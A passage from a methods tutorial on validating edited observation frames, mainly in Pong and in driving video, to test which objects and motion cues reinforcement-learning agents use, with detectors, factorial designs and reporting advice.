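A further problem with recorded driving is that a generated future can leave out things that really happened. Waymo (2026) can already simulate a recorded drive along a new route, and *HelloWorld* (2026) inserts pedestrians and motorbikes while keeping the road and the car's path. The system in *RISE* (2026) generates ten seconds of video from one recorded frame and a written description, then estimates the car's motion from the finished video. The tester therefore does not set the starting speed. If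 the tester joined this clip to the frames recorded before it, the car could seem to change speed abruptly.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, measured how much of the recorded events survives in generated video. They had two models generate what the camera would have recorded over the next second if the car had sped up or braked. A driving simulator supplied the true clip. They also simulated each drive without its main event, such as a car emerging from a side street. On their scale, 0 means the generated clip matches the version without the event, and 1 means it matches the true clip.

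The models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall. They produced fluent video but left out the emerging car, because it had not yet appeared in the frames they received. Zhang and colleagues then copied what the real recording showed during that second into the new camera view and let the models fill in only the gaps. This raised the scores to between 0.64 and 0.70.

A tester who removes a parked van from a recorded drive faces the same problem. If a car emerged from behind the van a second later, the model will probably omit it from both the edited and the unedited clip. The comparison is still fair, but it no longer concerns the recorded event. Copying the car in from the recording solves this only if its driver would have driven the same way without the van.

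## Checking an edit and separating its side effects from the agent's aims

Checks on an edited stack range from printing four numbers to training a separate network. A tester should start with the quick ones, since they catch the most common mistakes and some that the slower ones miss.

### Positions, speeds and accelerations

The quickest check is to print or plot the position of every moving object in the stack and the differences between frames. The positions must come from the array that the network receives, because a wrapper may still hold old frames. For a ball at 30, 33, 36 and 59, the differences are 3, 3 and 23, which makes the jump obvious. Subtracting the original stack from the edited one is just as quick. If the tester moved only the Pong ball, the result should be zero everywhere except in the patches around the ball's old and new positions.

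Inspecting plots works for a few stacks. For thousands, a program can flag every stack that exceeds a limit on speed or acceleration. The speed limit is the largest step in ordinary games, as suggested earlier, and the acceleration limit can be the largest change between consecutive steps in those games. Recordings of the trained agent's games can replace the training data for measuring these limits, since the ball obeys the same rules in both.

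Checking ranges alone misses a normal movement that happens in the wrong place. In an earlier example, a shift moved a bounce into open space, and the moved bounce has exactly the same differences as the real one. To catch this, the tester has to record where on the screen each change of direction happens.

Simple statistics can detect unusual sequences well. The detector in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) computes two numbers for each measured quantity over a short window, the average and a similarity score. The score falls as the sum of squared distances between the newest value and the earlier ones grows. On standard benchmarks, this detector matched or beat more elaborate ones, with accuracy about 5 percentage points higher on average and about 600 times less computation. The table applies both statistics to the example ball.

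| Ball positions | Average | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 33, 36, 39 (unedited) | 34.5 | 126 |
| 50, 53, 56, 59 (all frames shifted) | 54.5 | 126 |
| 30, 33, 36, 59 (newest frame shifted) | 39.5 | 2,046 |
| 30, 36, 33, 39 (middle frames swapped) | 34.5 | 126 |

The false jump is easy to see. But neither number depends on the order of the older frames, so the last stack passes even though the ball moves 6 pixels forward, 3 back and 6 forward again. The plain differences would show this.

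### Prediction errors

A tester can check an edit with a next-frame predictor, a network trained on ordinary play to predict each frame from the previous ones and the agent's action. The tester gives it the edited frames and measures how far its predictions are from the frames that follow. This can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to look for, such as a brick that vanishes before the ball reaches it.

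However, a large error can mean either that something abnormal happened or just that the event was hard to predict, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. If the direction of a new ball in Pong is hard to predict, a genuine serve could cause a larger error than a clumsy edit.

Prediction errors also tend to drift during an episode, so a tester who compares the steps after an edit with those before it may detect a change that the edit did not cause. Mittag and colleagues ran 15 detectors on episodes that contained no change, and eight seemed to find one. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing the edited episode with an otherwise identical episode without the edit, at the same time step. In an earlier benchmark, this comparison cut one detector's score from 0.90 to 0.54,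 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

Their detector averages its score over the last 20 steps, which improved its results on lasting faults but would obscure the effect of a short edit. If the score is usually about 0.8 and a false jump raises it to 10 for one step, the 20-step average is only about 1.3, so the tester should look at each step's score separately.

The ball also covers only a few of the 7,056 pixels in a frame. A predictor could leave it out and still have a low average error, so the tester should measure the error in a small patch around each object.

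Even a good predictor can miss a situation that is unfamiliar but develops normally. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) notes that detectors of altered transitions can't identify unfamiliar states. In the Pong test, the error around a consistently moved ball may be small even though the agent has rarely encountered a ball so far from the opponent. The error around the opponent's paddle may be larger, because the predicted paddle chases the ball. The test depends on that mismatch, so the tester should report it and leave it in.

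### Training a classifier to find the edits

The most demanding check is to train a classifier to tell edited sequences from ordinary ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the procedure. The tester collects equal numbers of both kinds, labels and shuffles them, and splits them into a training set and a test set. If the two kinds have the same distribution, the classifier should be right on about half the test set. With 200 test sequences, guessing scores 56% or higher about one time in 20, so evidence of a difference requires a somewhat higher score.

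Stacks from the same game look very similar, so they should all go into the same set. Otherwise, the classifier may recognise the game instead of the edit.

In the Pong test, the classifier can tell edited sequences from ordinary ones just by the distance between the ball and the opponent, because only the edited ones show the ball far away. The tester can cover the opponent's paddle in both kinds of sequence and choose ordinary sequences with the ball in similar places. If the classifier still succeeds, the edit has probably left a mark or made the ball move strangely.

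A score near 50% is weak evidence that an edit is clean. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found in simulations that tests based on accuracy detect real differences less often than statistical tests designed for the purpose. Rare mistakes are especially easy to miss. If 5% of the edited stacks contain a jump and the rest are perfect, even the best possible classifier is right only 52.5% of the time, although a limit on the ball's speed would find every jump.

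A classifier's success at detecting the edit doesn't show that the agent will react to it, because the classifier may pick up a faint difference in brightness that has no effect on the agent.

### The equal-distribution criterion

The four definitions of a plausible edit given earlier allow an edited history that could have happened but rarely would. A stricter criterion is that edited and ordinary sequences have the same distribution, so that every sequence is equally likely in both. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, express this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

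KL(P ‖ Q) = average of log(P/Q) over sequences drawn from P

Here P is the probability of a sequence in ordinary play and Q is its probability under the edit. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same, in which case no test can tell them apart better than guessing. In a study with ten participants, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that people noticed changes less often when the altered sequence followed the system's normal dynamics.

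An edit can satisfy every rule of motion and still fail this criterion. Suppose the ball is in the upper half of the screen in 50% of ordinary sequences and 80% of edited ones. The divergence is then at least 0.32 bits, even if every path is possible.

The Pong test can't meet this criterion, because ordinary play almost never separates the ball from the opponent. The tester could still apply the criterion to part of the picture by choosing edits that give the ball's paths, considered without the opponent, the same distribution as in ordinary games.

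### Crossing position with motion

These checks can reveal a false jump in an edit, but they don't measure how much the jump affects the agent. The tester can measure that by varying the ball's position and motion separately. In the examples from here on, positions are heights, so moving the ball from 39 to 59 moves it up.

The design needs four stacks. The ball's newest position is unchanged in two of them and 20 pixels higher in the other two. In each pair, one stack has normal motion and the other has a jump of 23 pixels. The table also gives invented probabilities that the agent moves its paddle up.

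| Newest position | Possible motion | Impossible motion |
|---|---|---|
| 39, original | 30, 33, 36, 39: probability 0.10 | 10, 13, 16, 39: probability 0.35 |
| 59, moved | 50, 53, 56, 59: probability 0.60 | 30, 33, 36, 59: probability 0.75 |

The key control is a stack with the ball at 10, 13, 16 and 39. It leaves the newest frame intact and shifts the ball back by 20 pixels in the three older ones. The ball makes the same jump as in an edit to the newest frame, but it ends up where it really is. If the agent's output changes, a change in the ball's current position can't be the reason.

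The effects follow by subtraction:

- Effect of position with normal motion: 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50
- Effect of the jump with the ball in its original place: 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25
- Interaction: 0.75 − 0.60 − 0.35 + 0.10 = −0.10

If the two effects simply added up, the probability with both changes would be 0.85. It is 0.75, so their combined effect is slightly smaller than the sum. Because probabilities can't exceed 1, that limit alone can produce a negative interaction. The tester can check for this by repeating the calculation with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper limit. The interaction is still negative, at −0.89, compared with separate effects of 2.60 and 1.58, so the limit on probabilities isn't its only cause.

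A tester who edited only the newest frame would have compared 0.75 with 0.10 and concluded that the ball's position had an effect of 0.65, which is 30% too high. The mistake could be much worse with another agent. Suppose a consistent move leaves the probability at 0.10, while either stack with a jump raises it to 0.60. A tester who edited only the newest frame would conclude that the agent follows the ball's position closely, when the position has no effect. If the jump instead made the agent move the paddle down, it could hide a real tendency to follow the ball.

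The effect of the jump includes everything the older frames contribute. An agent that aimed for the average of the ball's four heights would aim lower when they were 10, 13, 16 and 39, without calculating any speed. The earlier comparisons that distinguish the four reactions to a jump can help identify the cause.

An edit may change the agent's action because the agent reacts to something being wrong with the picture. Yang, Hung and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Resilient Q-network against Observational Interference*, trained an agent to do this. It estimates whether a frame is faulty, for example frozen, noisy or black, and uses one of two decision networks accordingly. An anomaly can change such an agent's action no matter which object the tester edited. Ordinary Atari agents have no built-in switch, but they might learn something similar if their training included faulty frames.

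No one seems to have published results from this four-stack design for an Atari agent. The closest measured precedent comes from video recognition. *What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) tested how much a network that recognises human actions relies on motion. Replacing all 16 frames of each clip with copies of one frame lowered accuracy from 79% to 54% on the UCF101 dataset, which suggested that motion contributed 25 percentage points. On Kinetics, a larger dataset, the gap was 15 points.

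Huang and colleagues suspected that motionless clips were unlike those the network was trained on, and that a single frame could miss the most informative moment. They therefore trained a second network to generate plausible motion from one frame, and picked a frame that the recognition network classified confidently. The gaps shrank to 6 and 5 points. The clips still contained no information about the real motion, so most of the apparent effect of motion had come from how they removed it.

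### Moving the ball and the opponent separately

For the Pong question, the tester shifts the ball and the opponent's paddle one at a time, each by the same amount in all four frames. In the next table, the shifts are upward, and the agent's own paddle starts level with the real ball.

| Edit | Ball height | Opponent height | Agent that follows the ball | Agent that follows the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
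| None | 39 | 39 | no change | no change |
| Ball up | 59 | 39 | moves up | no change |
| Opponent up | 39 | 59 | no change | moves up |
| Both up | 59 | 59 | moves up | moves up |

Many agents will probably fall between these two patterns. The tester can calculate each object's effect in the same way as the effects of position and motion. The last row helps to detect a reaction to the unusual distance between the objects. An agent may be reacting to that distance if its action changes when either object moves alone but not when both move together.

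Each object also needs its own jump control, which leaves the newest frame intact and shifts the object back in the older ones. That makes six stacks for each situation. The tester should repeat all six with downward shifts, because an agent that moves its paddle up whichever way the ball goes isn't following the ball.

The agent's normal paddle position may not match the ball's height. Greydanus and colleagues describe a Pong agent that positions its paddle to return the ball at a particular angle, often with a shot the opponent can't reach. The tester should therefore measure how the agent's behaviour differs from its behaviour on unedited frames, rather than the paddle's distance from the ball.

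The existing evidence comes mostly from scores. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often won games with the full 21 points. Against a person, or an opponent that tracked the ball only when it was approaching, they did no better than random play. This strongly suggests that the agents used the opponent's paddle. But a lower score after a change can also mean that an agent adapts poorly, as Delfosse and colleagues point out in their 2025 study. Editing each object separately and recording single decisions would show which object changes the action.

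Trying the test on an agent for which the correct result is already known would also help. Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found a decision tree for Pong that chose actions from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When they removed the opponent from the list of objects their agents received, the agents could play both ordinary Pong and a version with an invisible opponent. A tester could do the equivalent with pixels by training an agent on frames in which the opponent's paddle is always covered. If the test indicated that this agent followed the opponent, the test would be faulty.

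### Editing marks and timing

Cutting out an object and pasting it elsewhere can leave marks, such as a smudge where it used to be. The usual control is to remove the object and restore it in the same place with the same software. The agent should then behave as it does with the unedited frames. But if the software copies pixels exactly, the restored picture is identical to the original, so the control can't fail. The tester can instead leave the object where it is and paste an empty patch of background where the edit would have put the object.

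The control should alter as many frames as the real edit. *VideoSTF* (2026) did this with a model that describes videos and sometimes gets stuck repeating itself. Replacing two of 32 frames with frames from another video raised the repetition rate from 8% to 17%. Blurring the same two frames, adding noise, compressing them or cutting out patches caused no clear increase, so the model was reacting to the foreign content or the break in continuity, not to damaged pixels in general.

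Filling whole frames with neutral content is a poor control for an edit that moves one object, because replacing individual frames with grey patches, averages, noise or blurred copies can itself freeze or distort motion (*Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, 2026).

If the tester keeps the edit in place from step t onward, there are no more mixed stacks by t+3. The tester should record the agent's output at every step, but base conclusions about the ball on the output from t+3. A reaction that disappears by then probably came from the jump.

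Until then, the tester should replay the recorded actions in both runs, as in the simulator procedure, so that a reaction to the false jump can't move the agent's paddle. Waiting much longer isn't better, because the drawn ball will eventually bounce in the wrong place. For a recurrent agent, the tester first has to measure how long the jump affects the hidden state.

### Repeating the test on several trained agents

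Two agents trained with the same code can respond differently to an edit. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), such agents differ mainly because their networks start with different random weights and they gather different experience during training.

Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much this matters. They used eight algorithms to train agents for Space Invaders, Amidar and Breakout, with ten agents for each algorithm and game. They then made dozens of changes to the games, such as removing an enemy or moving a shield, in 30 situations taken from the play of an additional agent. An algorithm is interventionally robust if its agents choose similar actions after the same change. The measure is

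R = 1 − JSD / log₂ N

where N is the number of agents and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their action probabilities. This divergence is zero if all the agents have the same probabilities, and log₂ N if no two of them ever choose the same action. R is therefore 1 for complete agreement.

The best-performing agents typically reacted less like one another than agents with middling scores did. Some of the weakest agents were very consistent, and early in training many repeated the same default action. Rainbow was an exception in Space Invaders, where its agents both scored and agreed relatively well.

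R can be misleading in a game with few actions. Suppose five of ten agents move up after an edit and five move down. The divergence is 1 bit and log₂ 10 is about 3.32, so R is 0.70, which looks like fair agreement. With only three distinct movements, as in Pong, R can't fall below about 0.52. Avery and colleagues also calculated R for each unedited situation, which is a useful baseline. If the agents already disagreed before the edit, it isn't responsible for all of their disagreement afterward.

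Even the direction of an effect can vary between training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of language models, measured how strongly a model's behaviour depended on a particular part of its input. Three runs with the same training objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant. A researcher with only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the training method from a significant result.

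For claims about a training method, the number of trained agents therefore matters more than the number of edited frames. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), another language-model study, treats each training run as one observation, however many test cases it includes. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 stacks on each of ten Pong agents, and the agents' average effects have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of their mean is 0.20/√10, or about 0.06. Treating all 10,000 results as independent could give 0.002, making the finding seem about 30 times too precise.

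If the question is about one particular agent, such as one a company plans to use, other training runs are less relevant. The tester then needs situations from many separate games, because using neighbouring frames from one game nearly repeats the same test.

### What to report

A reader can judge or repeat the test if the report includes the following:

- the frame skip, stack size, cropping and merging, the probability of repeated actions, and the software versions
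- the object edited, the size and direction of the shift in processed pixels, and which frames contain it
- whether the edit changed the stored frames or only a copy
- the object's positions in at least one complete stack, before and after the edit
- the normal range of speeds and accelerations, and how many edited stacks the tester rejected and why
- any remaining mismatch, such as an opponent that does not chase the moved ball
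- the agent's output for all four combinations of position and motion, as well as the calculated effects
- the results of the remove-and-restore control
- the step at which the tester measured the output, and the actions replayed before it
- the numbers of agents, games and stacks, with a separate result for each agent

Agents that respond differently from the rest should stay in the results. If nine of ten Pong agents follow the opponent and one follows the ball, that one may be the most interesting.

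### When inconsistent frames are useful

Impossible inputs never occur in ordinary play, which makes them useful for testing whether an agent uses its older frames. If its output stays the same when those frames contradict the newest one, the agent may not be using motion at all, and a consistent edit would be a waste of effort. Impossible inputs are also useful for the questions about camera faults mentioned earlier.

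*Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test models that answer questions about short videos. When shown only the last frame, three of five models lost 14 to 15 points of accuracy, after adjustment for what a constant answer would score. Shuffling 16 frames lowered the scores of two of three models by about 10 points and the third's by only 1.5. The large losses are good evidence that some models use more than the last frame.

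Part of a drop in score can still come from the strangeness of the input. The models sometimes refused to answer from a single image, which lowers the score without showing that they would otherwise have used motion. Hanif and colleagues address this by comparing questions that require motion, on which one model lost 19.7 points, with questions that don't, on which it lost 3.0. A Pong tester could similarly compare a jump when the ball is approaching the agent with an equal jump when the ball is moving away and the agent has less need to know its speed.

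Hanif and colleagues caution that a result near zero does not establish that a model ignores timing. The jump may be too small to matter, or the situation may call for the same action at any speed. The tester can try several jump sizes and choose moments when the right action for a ball at a given height depends on its direction.

A large reaction to an impossible stack shows that the older frames matter, but not which object the agent follows. A Pong agent could react strongly to a jumping ball and still rely on the opponent's paddle whenever the ball moves normally. Inconsistent frames are therefore a good way to decide whether motion needs attention. If it does, the tester needs consistent edits to find out which object the agent follows.
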